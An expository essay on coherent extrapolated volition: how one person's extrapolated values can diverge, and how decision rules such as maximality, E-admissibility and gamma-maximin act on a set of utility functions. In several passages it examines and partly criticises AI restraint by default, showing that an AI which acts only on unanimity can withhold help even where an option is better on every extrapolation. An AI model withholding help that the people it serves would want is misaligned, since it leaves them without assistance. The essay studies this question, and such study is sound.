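# Acting only where every admissible extrapolation of a person's values agrees

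## What extrapolated values are and why they can differ

A person's extrapolated values are the values they would hold after learning more, thinking for longer and becoming more like the person they wish to be. The idea matters in AI safety because people often ask for things they would turn down if they understood them better, and a powerful machine that carried out every request to the letter could do great harm. An AI that served extrapolated values would avoid some of that harm, but those values can depend on how the person learns and reflects. Someone who hears the same arguments in another order, or in another mood, may end up wanting something else.

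One response is for the AI to collect every reasonable answer to what the person would want, and to act only where all the answers agree. This may be safe, but it could keep the AI from acting in the cases where a person most needs help. Other rules, such as weighting the answers or using a bargaining procedure to settle on a compromise between them, would have the AI do more.

### Fred and the diamond

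*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains extrapolation with an example. (Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses box A and asks a friend to hand it to him. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B.

Fred decides on box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is for box B. The friend finds that volition by working out which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This step is the extrapolation, and in Fred's case it is so short that most people would skip it and simply say that Fred wants box B.

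Yudkowsky gives four explanations of why giving Fred box A doesn't help him when the diamond is in box B. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and he will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. Finally, he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. All four explanations support giving him box B, so nobody needs to decide which is the real reason.

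Even a simple request can have two extrapolations, depending on whether the helper considers what the person would enjoy or what they would choose if fully informed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of a vegetarian who would get the most pleasure from pepperoni pizza. A helper who goes by enjoyment would bring pepperoni, but one who goes by what the vegetarian would choose knowing all the facts would not. The entry treats bringing pepperoni as a failure to help.

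Extrapolation can also do much more than correct a belief about what a box contains. Arbital lists three directions for extrapolating one person's values: more knowledge of facts, a fuller hearing of the arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. As an example of the second, a man set on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. As an example of the third, someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing they act purely out of public spirit, might stop after seeing how much of their motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

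Yudkowsky gives a darker example of the third kind. Fred decides to kill Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. This is a rationalization of Fred's hatred for Steve, and Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

This verdict is easy to reach because Fred already condemns the motive that drives him. Many people have conflicting motives and condemn neither. Someone torn between ambition and a quiet life may have no settled view about which should give way. If following either desire would lead them to remove the other, the result depends on which desire guides the change. Arbital leaves open which parts of a self ought to control the others.

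### The 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky asked what to do with a superintelligent AI once somebody knew how to give it a goal. He proposed that the AI first work out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would then act on those wishes where they agree.

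Agreement here is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky says that it is no majority vote. A strong and settled preference in 10% of humanity might hold its own against a weak, confused one in 60%. He also wanted a bias towards prevention. The AI needs less agreement to rule out some narrow range of futures than to steer people into one, so it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,'" and attentive to any "no". (A case about cheesecake, with an 80% probability in it, belongs to this part of the argument, and it raises problems of scale that need a treatment of their own.)

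He then names three quantities that measure what can go wrong with an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected better ones to replace them, but people still use the terms.

*Spread* occurs when the extrapolated wish is unpredictable, intractable or random. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. But if you have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on a quantum event, an undiscovered fact or a calculation too large to carry out, the extrapolation gives several possible answers.

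*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but if you got none, you would complain that you had wanted one. No course of action would satisfy you, even if the AI could predict your reaction perfectly.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. If you plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but another week's thought would show you how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, the distance is short because you would readily accept the better plan once you saw it. At medium distance, you would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, your present self would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping each other should stay at short distances, because they extrapolate badly and like to interfere with others for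 their own good. On this view, if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, the matter is settled.

The three quantities affect one another. A wish to be a better person adds distance and can either increase or reduce spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't choose between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, so becoming nicer removes the spread. But if the person is undecided about what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty carries into hundreds or millions of later choices, and the spread grows with every step. This second possibility is a worry for anyone who hopes that more reflection will always narrow down the answers.

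### From spread to restraint

In 2004, Yudkowsky gives two answers to what an AI should do when an extrapolation comes out spread. Where the future course of humankind is not predictable, the AI should take that into account and "leave options open, waiting for our decision". A young AI faced with too much chaos, to which spread and muddle both contribute, "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. If human volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

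People usually quote the third statement, which Yudkowsky wrote in a comment in August 2008, during a run of essays on the nature of morality. It appears in the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded. He meant the "coherent" in the name as a limit on action, and was correcting readers who took it as a promise that extrapolated wishes will turn out coherent. A friendly AI run on an extrapolated human "should only act on the coherent parts". Where there are several attractors, it should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". An attractor here is a settled set of values that reflection can lead a person into and that the person would then not want to leave. To satisfice is to settle for what is good enough, so a satisficing avenue is presumably a course of action that is good enough according to each set of values the person might end up with.

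These three statements all favour restraint, but they require different behaviour. An AI that has shut itself down cannot keep options open. Suppose a woman has until Friday to accept an offer of a house, and her extrapolations disagree about whether she should. If the AI does nothing, the offer lapses. To keep the option open, the AI would have to ask the seller for another week, which is itself an action that some of her extrapolations might not want. Restraint therefore needs to be defined more exactly than in any of the three passages.

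The 2008 comment also refers to *an* extrapolated human, in the singular. The 2004 proposal is mostly about combining the wishes of billions of people, and most of the argument over CEV has been about whether those wishes would agree. But Yudkowsky's correction applies even to one person. According to LessWrong, people often use "CEV" for what the idealized version of a single person would want, with no thought of building an AI. What follows covers only how one person's extrapolated values can differ, because that is already puzzling without the questions of fairness, voting and power that conflicts between people raise.

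Arbital gives advice close to the 2008 comment. If extrapolated wishes fail to cohere in some places, a friendly AI should ignore those places. For example, if people all want to escape being eaten by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but their preferences about pizza toppings vary widely, the AI should prevent them from being eaten and stay out of the choice of toppings. If the wishes fail to cohere *everywhere*, the more likely explanation is that the designers picked a silly way to extrapolate, and they should rethink it. Arbital also warns that a project that takes a dozen tries at defining extrapolation will probably stop at the first definition whose remaining flaws nobody can see.

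Arbital gives other reasons for caution about CEV. It says CEV is meant for designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. It warns against making CEV the target for a first powerful AI, because that would give the AI an open-ended mission of its own. Even the phrase "know more" is complicated and value-laden, and the AI would have to learn what people mean by such phrases correctly on the first try. Arbital recommends that the first system carry out limited tasks and reserves CEV for the second. CEV's restraint doesn't remove the need to get the engineering right, since an AI that misjudges where a person's extrapolations agree will act confidently where they disagree.

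### Utility functions and the admissible set

Yudkowsky describes coherence in words and as a matter of degree, without a formal decision rule or a set of utility functions. The version that can be studied exactly is a reconstruction that uses some tools from decision theory. In it, the AI has one utility function for each reasonable extrapolation and acts only where they all agree.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The numbers also have to cover risk. If a gamble leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

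p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

and a person with utility function u prefers the gamble whose expected utility is higher. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency. One of these is that the preferences never run in a circle.

Real people break that condition. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits this person, because the number for onions would have to be larger than itself. In his 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky writes that he is not a consistent maximizer of expected utility either. He treats his present values as an approximation to those he would hold after hearing all the arguments, so far as such an extrapolation is coherent.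 The reconstruction thus assumes that reflection removes such cycles, so that each finished extrapolation has a utility function even though actual people do not.

How it irons them out may vary. Arbital suggests asking what the pizza eater would request after learning about circular preferences, and allows that the reply might vary wildly with the way somebody explains the concept. Suppose that the pizza eater, on seeing the circle, gives up one of the three preferences and keeps the other two. There are three ways to do that, and each leaves a consistent ranking. With 10 for the favourite topping, 4 for the second and 0 for the last, and a large negative number for a poisoned slice, the extrapolations look like this:

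| Outcome | Gives up "mushrooms over onions" | Gives up "onions over pineapple" | Gives up "pineapple over mushrooms" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onions | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Pineapple | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Poisoned slice | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 |

The person's circular preferences have now been extrapolated into three consistent utility functions. These make up the admissible set, which contains one utility function for each extrapolation that counts as reasonable. An AI that acts only where all three agree will take away a poisoned slice but will not interfere with the choice of topping. A majority vote would not settle the topping either, because two of the three functions rank onions over pineapple, two rank pineapple over mushrooms, and two rank mushrooms over onions, which is the same cycle the person started with.

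The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, because changing them doesn't change which gambles the person prefers. In the first column, an even chance of onions or mushrooms has expected utility 5, so that version of the person prefers the gamble to a sure slice with pineapple, at 4. If we double every number in the column and add 30, onions become 50, pineapple 38 and mushrooms 30, and the gamble, now at 40, still beats pineapple. In general, if v = a·u + b, with a positive, then the expected utility of any gamble under v is a times its expected utility under u, plus b, so the order of the gambles stays the same.

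Because of this, the result of any rule that adds scores across the columns depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Each topping now totals 14, but if we multiply the last column by 100, which changes nothing about what that version of the person wants, mushrooms win by a wide margin. Agreement doesn't depend on scale, so every column still ranks a clean slice over a poisoned one however we rescale them. This is an advantage of the cautious rule, which doesn't require us to decide how much a preference in one extrapolation is worth in another.

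The reconstruction drops parts of Yudkowsky's account. It can't represent a 30% chance of wanting a banana, because an extrapolation is either in the set or out of it. One that the person has a 1% chance of reaching can block an action as effectively as one at 90%. The reconstruction also drops distance and the bias towards prevention, unless someone adds them back. The result then depends on which extrapolations are in the set. Hardly anyone would admit Yudkowsky's joke procedure, which replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes off the waving leaves, but other cases are less obvious. Even with the set fixed, "act only where they agree" could mean that the AI looks for an option that every function ranks first, or for one that every function ranks above doing nothing.

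Knowing which extrapolations are in the set also doesn't explain why the person has more than one. The banana example doesn't distinguish between a wish that is already determined but unknown and a wish that depends on a future quantum event. More evidence about the person would remove the first kind of variation, but an AI would have to wait for the event to remove the second.

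## Sartre's student: unknown values and indeterminate values

In occupied France, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre could stay at home with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to escape to Britain and join the Free French Forces. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would still have been hard even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and exactly how his mother would fare without him.

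Suppose an AI can get him papers for the crossing. It extrapolates his values and finds that he would put his mother first after one course of reflection and the war first after another. Here are two utility functions for him, with a third option in which the AI has found a slightly safer boat. They share a scale for convenience, but nothing so far justifies comparing numbers across columns.

| Option | He puts his mother first | He puts the war first |
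| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 10 | 4 |
| Leave | 4 | 10 |
| Leave by the safer boat | 5 | 11 |

Perhaps one column shows what he would really want, but the AI doesn't know which one, so his values are unknown. Or perhaps no fact makes either column the right one, so his values are indeterminate. The numbers are the same in both cases, but the AI should behave differently in each.

### What the AI can learn by waiting

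If the student's values are unknown, the AI can give each column a probability. At even odds, staying and leaving are both worth 7. If the AI could find out which column was right before choosing whether he stays or leaves, he would get 10 either way, so the information is worth up to 3. The AI should question him, or wait and watch him, as long as he loses less from this than the information is worth.

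If his values are indeterminate, neither of the two utility functions in the AI's set is uniquely right. Both may still be there after a very long conversation, and the boat may leave in the meantime.

Reflection may also fail to help because the student lacks a relevant experience. He has never left his mother alone in an occupied country, and he can't learn what that is like by thinking harder. Weirich notes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that a utility that is imprecise for this reason may stay imprecise however much the person reflects.

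Waiting can still be worthwhile when there is nothing to find out, because the student may settle the matter himself. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people can create reasons by committing themselves, an idea John Broome takes up in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. By committing himself to his mother, the student could make looking after her more valuable to him. Broome adds that values people make for themselves can also conflict, so commitment won't settle every choice. But the possibility of commitment gives the AI a second reason to leave options open, besides the chance of finding evidence when the student's values are unknown.

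Yudkowsky's list of the causes of spread mixes the unknown with the indeterminate. Undiscovered facts and the results of calculations too large for any computer are already settled, but a quantum event isn't settled until it happens. Yudkowsky says that the versions of Fred in different branches of a quantum universe would write different AIs.

Waiting for a quantum event helps only if the event is in the student's actual future. If it would happen during an imaginary year of reflection, it will never happen. Physics might still give exact odds for it, so the AI can have probabilities even where there is no fact to discover.

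Yudkowsky's list also leaves out a source of spread that would remain even with complete knowledge. Suppose the AI knows for certain that the student would put his mother first if he heard her arguments last, and the war first if he heard his friends' arguments last. No physical event or calculation is in doubt, but the AI still has two extrapolations. It could ask which order he would want it to use, since Yudkowsky wants each volition extrapolated as the person wishes. But if he has no view, or if his view depends on whom he spoke to last, asking doesn't settle which order to use.

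More information can even break up an agreement. Suppose that, for each order in which he might hear the arguments, the AI is 60% confident that he would put his mother first. Staying is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 under each order and leaving is worth 6.4, so the two orders agree and the AI helps him stay. If it had simulated his reflection more carefully, it might have found that one order leads to his mother and the other to the war, so that the orders agreed only because of its ignorance. An AI that acts only on agreement therefore has to ask whether the agreement would survive further study.

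### A slightly safer boat

Even if neither option is better, it doesn't follow that they are equally good and that the student may as well toss a coin. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check whether two options are equally good. Leaving by a slightly safer boat is better than leaving by the first one. If staying and leaving by the first boat were equally good, leaving by the safer boat would also be better than staying. But the student can understand that the second boat is a little safer and still not prefer leaving on it to staying with his mother. So staying and leaving by the first boat are not equally good.

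In the table, staying and leaving tie at 7 if the two columns have even odds, so leaving on the safer boat, worth 8, is better than staying. If we have only the set of columns, with no odds on them, staying scores 10 to the safer boat's 5 in the mother-first column, but 4 to its 11 in the other. Leaving would have to improve by more than 6 points in the mother-first column to score higher than staying in both.

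Wang argues that current AI agents cannot draw this distinction. A system that adds up its objectives into a single score always finds that one option is better or that they tie. Other systems list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Such a list can contain both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because neither beats the other on every objective, although no human finds that choice hard. A set of extrapolations does better because it treats two options as equal if they tie under every extrapolation and as incomparable if the extrapolations disagree, and no reasonable extrapolation would put the cake first.

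The test shows that there is no exact tie, but it doesn't show that the student's values are indeterminate. Epistemicists about hard choices hold that either one option is better or the two are equal, and that people cannot find out which. On this view, the student fails to prefer the safer boat because he can't tell how far apart the options were to begin with. *Parity versus Ignorance* sets out to defend epistemicism, which it describes as often mentioned but rarely defended. Wang calls it a minority position and rejects it without arguing against it.

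If epistemicism were true, one column would be right, so it would make sense to assign probabilities to the columns, but asking and waiting would be useless because the AI could never learn which one was right. If the AI studies the student for years and can't rule out either column, it still can't tell whether his values are indeterminate or permanently hidden.

One argument against epistemicism starts from a series of crossings, each a little safer than the one before. The series runs from almost certain death, where staying is better, to an easy crossing, where leaving is better. According to the epistemicist, staying stops being better at one exact point in the series, and nobody could ever detect that point. Broome (1997), in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?*, considers the same kind of boundary for colours, where one shade stops being redder than another, and doesn't believe that redness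 can have an undetectable boundary.

The objection is weaker for extrapolated values. If the AI fixes the order of the arguments and every other detail, and runs the student's reflection once for each crossing, his answer may well flip at some exact point. But it is hard to believe that one way of fixing those details is the correct one when nothing about him could ever reveal which.

### Levi's argument against probabilities over values

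The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that nobody can be uncertain about which of several value judgments is true, because value judgments are neither true nor false. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) explains the idea with two men, George and Tony, who agree about how good each outcome would be but disagree about the probabilities. To reason together fairly, each suspends judgment between his own probabilities and the other's.

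Suppose that one of their probability functions were true and the other false. Suspending judgment would mean giving George's function some probability x of being the true one, and Tony's 1 − x. The probability of any event h would then be

x·p_G(h) + (1 − x)·p_T(h)

where p_G is George's function and p_T is Tony's. But this is simply a new probability function. Unless x is 0 or 1, it differs from both of theirs wherever they disagree. Anyone who adopts it has a definite opinion about h and has stopped suspending judgment. Levi concludes that the functions were never candidates for truth. He makes the same claim about expected utility functions and value judgments, and credits the statistician Leonard Savage with a sketch of the argument.

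In the student's case, if the AI gives the mother-first column a probability of 0.6, staying is worth 7.6 and leaving 6.4. This collapses the two value functions into one ranking, with a fixed rate for trading the war against his mother, as if there had never been any doubt. Levi would have the AI keep both functions and treat each as permissible to use.

In Levi's theory, the set comes from commitments that don't settle every comparison. *Value Structures* (2012), a chapter of his book *Hard Choices*, gives the example of Jones, who owes Smith money. Jones's commitment to paying his debts ranks paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying, but leaves open how the two compare, which is different from ranking them as equal. Similarly, the student's love for his mother and his loyalty to France would both rule out deserting her to work for the occupiers, but they leave open whether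 he should stay or fight.

A realist, who thinks that value judgments can be true or false, can answer that the average guides action and is not a new opinion about what is true. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. If you have one of these coins and think both kinds equally likely, you should bet on heads at 50%, but you don't believe that the coin is fair. After nine heads in ten tosses you would be nearly sure that it was the 70% kind, while someone certain that the coin was fair would still bet at 50%. Similarly, an AI that is 60% sure of one column and an AI that is certain of the averaged values would act the same today, but only the first would change its mind after hearing the student talk about his mother.

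This is a good reply where evidence can change the probabilities. It works less well for the epistemicist, whose ignorance is permanent. If nothing could ever change the 60%, the two AIs would always act alike, and it's unclear what the first AI's doubt would consist of or where the 60% came from.

Levi's argument has another limit when applied to extrapolation. He grants that it's true or false *that George has* certain probabilities, because that is a fact about George's life. "After a year of reading, the student would put his mother first" is the same kind of claim, so Levi wouldn't object to an AI assigning it a probability. His objection applies later, when the AI knows what the student would conclude after each course of reflection and has to take one of those conclusions as his. Anyone who assigns probabilities to that choice has to explain what fact they are about.

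### Is it vague which option is better?

Broome's 1997 paper attributes the difficulty to the word "better", which it argues is vague in the same way as "more impressive". Broome thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. Impressiveness depends on size, place in the landscape, technical achievement and more, and it's indeterminate how these weigh against each other.

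He draws on the most widely held theory of vagueness, supervaluationism. There are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, which Broome calls sharpenings. One sharpening of "red" draws the line at one shade of reddish orange, and another draws it a little further along. A statement is true if it's true on every sharpening. The columns of the student's table work like sharpenings of "what he would want". In each column, either staying or leaving is better, so it's true that one of them is better. But which one is better differs between the columns, so it isn't true that staying is better, and it isn't true that leaving is. Similarly, the law of excluded middle holds for a borderline shade because it's either red or not red on every sharpening, although neither description is true of it.

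The rival view is that staying is definitely not better, leaving is definitely not better, and they are definitely not equal. Broome calls this hard indeterminacy, and calls the vague kind soft. His main argument against hard indeterminacy in 1997 uses the collapsing principle, which says that if it's false that Y is greater than X, but not false that X is greater than Y, then X is greater. He imagines an official in Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians, choosing whether to name the next one after Exe or Wye. If it's false that Wye is the greater Australian, but not false that Exe is, the official should choose Exe without hesitating.

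Suppose that the middle crossings in the series of ever safer ones are definitely neither better nor worse than staying. Near the safer end of that middle stretch, there should be crossings for which staying is definitely not better, while it's vague whether leaving is better. By the collapsing principle, leaving is better in all of those cases, so the vague border disappears and the middle stretch ends abruptly. Broome finds such a sharp edge implausible and concludes that the whole stretch is vague. He admits that his own view also has an edge, between the crossings that are truly better and those for which this isn't quite true, but he finds that edge less objectionable.

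The collapsing principle fails in some cases. The philosopher Luke Elson gave a counterexample, which Broome accepts in his later chapter. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size matters in no other way. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

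Broome replies that Elson's preference is highly contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. He also argues that the case for leaving seems to get steadily stronger as crossings become safer, even in the middle stretch. Vagueness can account for this, since each safer crossing beats staying on more of the sharpenings. If the middle crossings are all definitely not better and definitely not worse than staying, they all have the same status, and something else would have to explain the improvement. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive too. Elson also thinks it may be vague which option is better, but argues for this in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* without the collapsing principle.

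The answer affects what the AI may do. In his later chapter, Broome assumes that, with two options and nothing else at stake, someone may choose one exactly when the other isn't better. If staying is definitely not better than leaving, the AI may help the student leave or stay. If it's vague whether staying is better, it's also vague whether the AI may help him leave.

### When permission is indeterminate

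Susanna Rinard accepts this consequence and builds a decision theory on it. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) is about people whose beliefs are best described by a set of probability functions, but the idea carries over to sets of utility functions. An action is determinately permissible if every function in the set permits it, and determinately impermissible if none does. If some permit it and others don't, it's indeterminate whether it is permissible. Rinard thinks other writers overlooked this view because they assumed that a decision theory must classify every action as permissible or impermissible.

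It's indeterminate whether the AI may get the student his papers, but that doesn't by itself support an AI that acts only where all the extrapolations agree. If he will stay unless someone gets him papers, doing nothing amounts to choosing "stay", and it's just as indeterminate whether the AI may do that. If some kind of help would be better than nothing on both extrapolations, doing nothing is determinately wrong, even though the extrapolations disagree about which help is best. Rinard's theory gives no special protection to inaction, so anyone who wants the AI to hold back by default needs a separate argument.

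The theory does well on a problem from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), which argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) gives a version with numbers. You know nothing about whether some claim is true. Bet A costs you 10 if it is true and pays 15 if it is false, and a moment later you can take bet B, which does the reverse. Together they pay 5 whatever happens, so it seems foolish to refuse both. Refusing A is the better choice only if the claim is at least 60% likely, and refusing B only if it is at most 40% likely. No single probability meets both conditions, so refusing both is determinately impermissible, although each refusal alone is indeterminate.

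Bradley then shows that the same feature causes a problem in another case. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on a second draw would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Both times they prefer the bet whose chances they know. But the first choice requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. No probability function supports both, so on Rinard's theory the pair of choices is determinately impermissible. Bradley objects that people adopted sets of probabilities partly to make sense of these preferences. Karge (2021) modifies the supervaluationist rule to meet both Elga's objection and Bradley's.

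Bradley's complaint matters less for a set of extrapolations. A person's reflection can end in more than one place, so the set would exist even if nobody disliked unknown odds. But the student's AI would face a similar restriction. Rinard's theory would rule out a compromise, such as work for the resistance near his mother's home, if neither column ranked it first, even if it came a very close second in both.

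### Choosing at random

Rinard's theory gives no guidance on what to do next when a choice is indeterminate. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), J. Robert G. Williams tries to provide some, using a borrowed thought experiment about a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha goes in, someone called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment of perhaps 100 dollars that will pay Omega thousands. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 and refusing 10. If not, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90, since Alpha can at least spend the money on a last party.

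If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, the expected values would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. Williams thinks no such calculation is available when it's indeterminate whether Alpha survives. On Williams's theory, each sharpening of "Alpha survives" comes with its own utilities, and Alpha's state of mind is the whole set. A rule called Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, by which Alpha picks at random, with the chance of each option matching the share of sharpenings that favour it.

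The share of sharpenings behaves mathematically like a probability, but Williams uses it differently. Suppose 60% of the sharpenings put the student's mother first and have the numbers in the first column, and the rest have the numbers in the second. An AI maximizing expected utility would help him stay every time, while an AI following Randomize would help him stay 60% of the time. If leaving were worth 100 instead of 10 in the second column, its expected utility would be 42.4 against 7.6 for staying, and the expected-utility AI would switch to helping him leave every time. Randomize would still give staying a 60% chance, because it depends only on which option scores higher in each column.

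Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to let a coin decide. A fair coin toss between staying and leaving is worth 7 in both columns of the student's table, while each column contains an option worth 10. No column ranks the toss first, so Caprice forbids it, although it permits both staying and leaving. A person may be able to choose an option at random without deciding to use a lottery. It's harder to say what the difference would be for an AI that uses a random number generator.

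The case for choosing at random is also weaker for the student than for Alpha. Williams sketches an argument by elimination for why the view is worth exploring. If Alpha always invested, however small the return, he would be treating indeterminate survival as survival, and if he always refused, he would be treating it as death. If he invested only above some level of return, Williams argues, he would need a non-classical theory in which truth comes in degrees. The argument depends on the assumption that what matters to Alpha is whether he survives. Williams warns that indeterminacy may call for different attitudes in different cases, although Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* also applies the theory to conflicts of value. A student who would always choose his mother needn't be assuming that she determinately comes first, since he may just be sticking with what he has.

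Williams discusses an interpretation on which people who must act in an indeterminate case do make a judgment, though on an arbitrary basis. This fits the student fairly well, since he may have to choose a life without a decisive reason, and that choice then becomes part of who he is. An AI that chose at random for him would be making that judgment in his place.

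## Two extrapolations and three options: how the decision rules differ

An AI that won't make the student's choice at random needs another way to choose an action based on a set of utility functions. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for this, and the rules give different answers even when the set contains only two functions.

Suppose the AI can get the student to Britain (option f), settle him and his mother in a quiet village where he can look after her until the war ends (g), or find him work with the resistance near home (h). If it does nothing (the default, d), he will stay at home and keep looking for a boat by himself, which does little for the war or his mother.

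| Option | u₁: he puts the war first | u₂: he puts his mother first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f: Britain | 1 | 0 |
| g: the village | 0 | 1 |
| h: resistance work near home | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| d: the AI does nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In each column, the option he likes best scores 1 and the one he likes least scores 0. The scores in between come from comparing options with gambles. Resistance work scores 0.4 in the first column because the student who puts the war first would be indifferent between it and a lottery with a 40% chance of Britain and a 60% chance of the village.

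### From sets of probabilities to sets of utilities

The rows for f, g and h adapt an example that *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses to distinguish three decision rules. In the original, f yields 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, g yields the reverse, and h yields 0.4 either way. The person knows exactly how much each outcome is worth to them, but their probability for the event could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The expected values of f and g can therefore each be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, while that of h is always 0.4.

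Most of the literature on these rules is about people like this, who have exact values and inexact beliefs. The student's case is the opposite, since the AI may know exactly what each option would lead to and still have two utility functions for him. The rules still apply because they use only the expected utility that each probability function in the set gives each option. If we replace "the expected utility of a under the probability function p" with "the score of a under the extrapolation u", every definition still makes sense.

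Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, states the theory generally, starting from a set of permissible utility functions over the options, whatever the reason there is more than one. If someone's beliefs and values are both unsettled, he pairs every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function, and each pair gives one expected utility function. If the AI also had three probability functions for whether the boat would reach Britain, the student's table would have six columns.

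Schervish and colleagues apply all their probability functions to a single utility function, so 0.4 under one is worth the same as 0.4 under another, and no normalization is needed. Levi's permissible utility functions have no shared zero or unit, so a rule that compares a number in the student's first column with a number in his second does need a normalization.

Sets of probabilities are also usually convex, whereas the student's set has only two members, but this makes no difference for this table. If we average the columns with weight w on the first, f scores w and g scores 1 − w. One of these is always at least 0.5, so h, which scores 0.4, never comes first.

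### What each rule permits

Let A be the set of available options, including the default, and let U be the admissible set.

An option a is unanimously best if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in U and every b in A. No option in the table qualifies, because f is best only in the first column and g only in the second.

An option a dominates b if u(a) > u(b) for every u in U. The table has only one such case, where h scores 0.4 and d scores 0.3 in both columns, so resistance work is the only unanimous improvement.

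Maximality permits a if no b in A dominates it. It forbids d and permits f, g and h.

E-admissibility permits a if there is some u in U for which u(a) ≥ u(b) for every b in A. It permits f, because of the first column, and g, because of the second. It forbids h, which comes second in both columns. (This is the rule that Williams calls Caprice.)

Gamma-maximin picks the option whose lowest score across U is highest. The lowest scores are 0 for f, 0 for g, 0.4 for h and 0.3 for d, so it picks h. The "gamma" in the name is the Greek letter statisticians use for the set of probability functions.

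Interval dominance looks at the range of scores that an option gets. It forbids b if some other option's lowest score is higher than b's highest score, that is, if

min u(a) > max u(b)

where the minimum and the maximum run over all u in U. Scores for f and g range from 0 to 1, while h has only 0.4 and d only 0.3. So h rules out d, and the other three remain.

| Rule | Permits |
| --- | --- |
| Take only what is unanimously best | nothing |
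| Take only a unanimous improvement on d | h |
| Maximality | f, g, h |
| E-admissibility | f, g |
| Gamma-maximin | h |
| Interval dominance | f, g, h |

Finding resistance work for the student is the only action that is better than doing nothing on both extrapolations, but E-admissibility forbids it. The rule also forbids leaving him alone, since d comes third in both columns. An AI that followed it would have to send him to Britain or to the village, and each of these ranks last on one of his two extrapolations.

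An AI that acts only on an option every extrapolation ranks best makes a different mistake. There is no such option here, so the AI does nothing and the student ends up with d, even though h scores higher in both columns. If "act only where they agree" instead means acting when both extrapolations prefer an option to doing nothing, the AI finds him the job.

### Rules that need a common scale

Interval dominance compares one option's score in one column with another option's score in a different column. Halving every number in the second column doesn't change what the mother-first student wants, but h now scores 0.4 and 0.2, and d scores 0.3 and 0.15. Because h's lowest score is no longer above d's highest, interval dominance permits the AI to do nothing, although h still beats d in both columns.

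Gamma-maximin is even more sensitive. If we add 10 to every number in the second column, the lowest scores are 1 for f, 0 for g, 0.4 for h and 0.3 for d, and the rule picks Britain. If we add 10 to the first column instead, it picks the village. The compromise wins in the original table only because both columns happen to run from 0 to 1. That may be a fair convention, but it needs justification. Dominance, maximality and E-admissibility only compare numbers within a column, so rescaling doesn't affect them.

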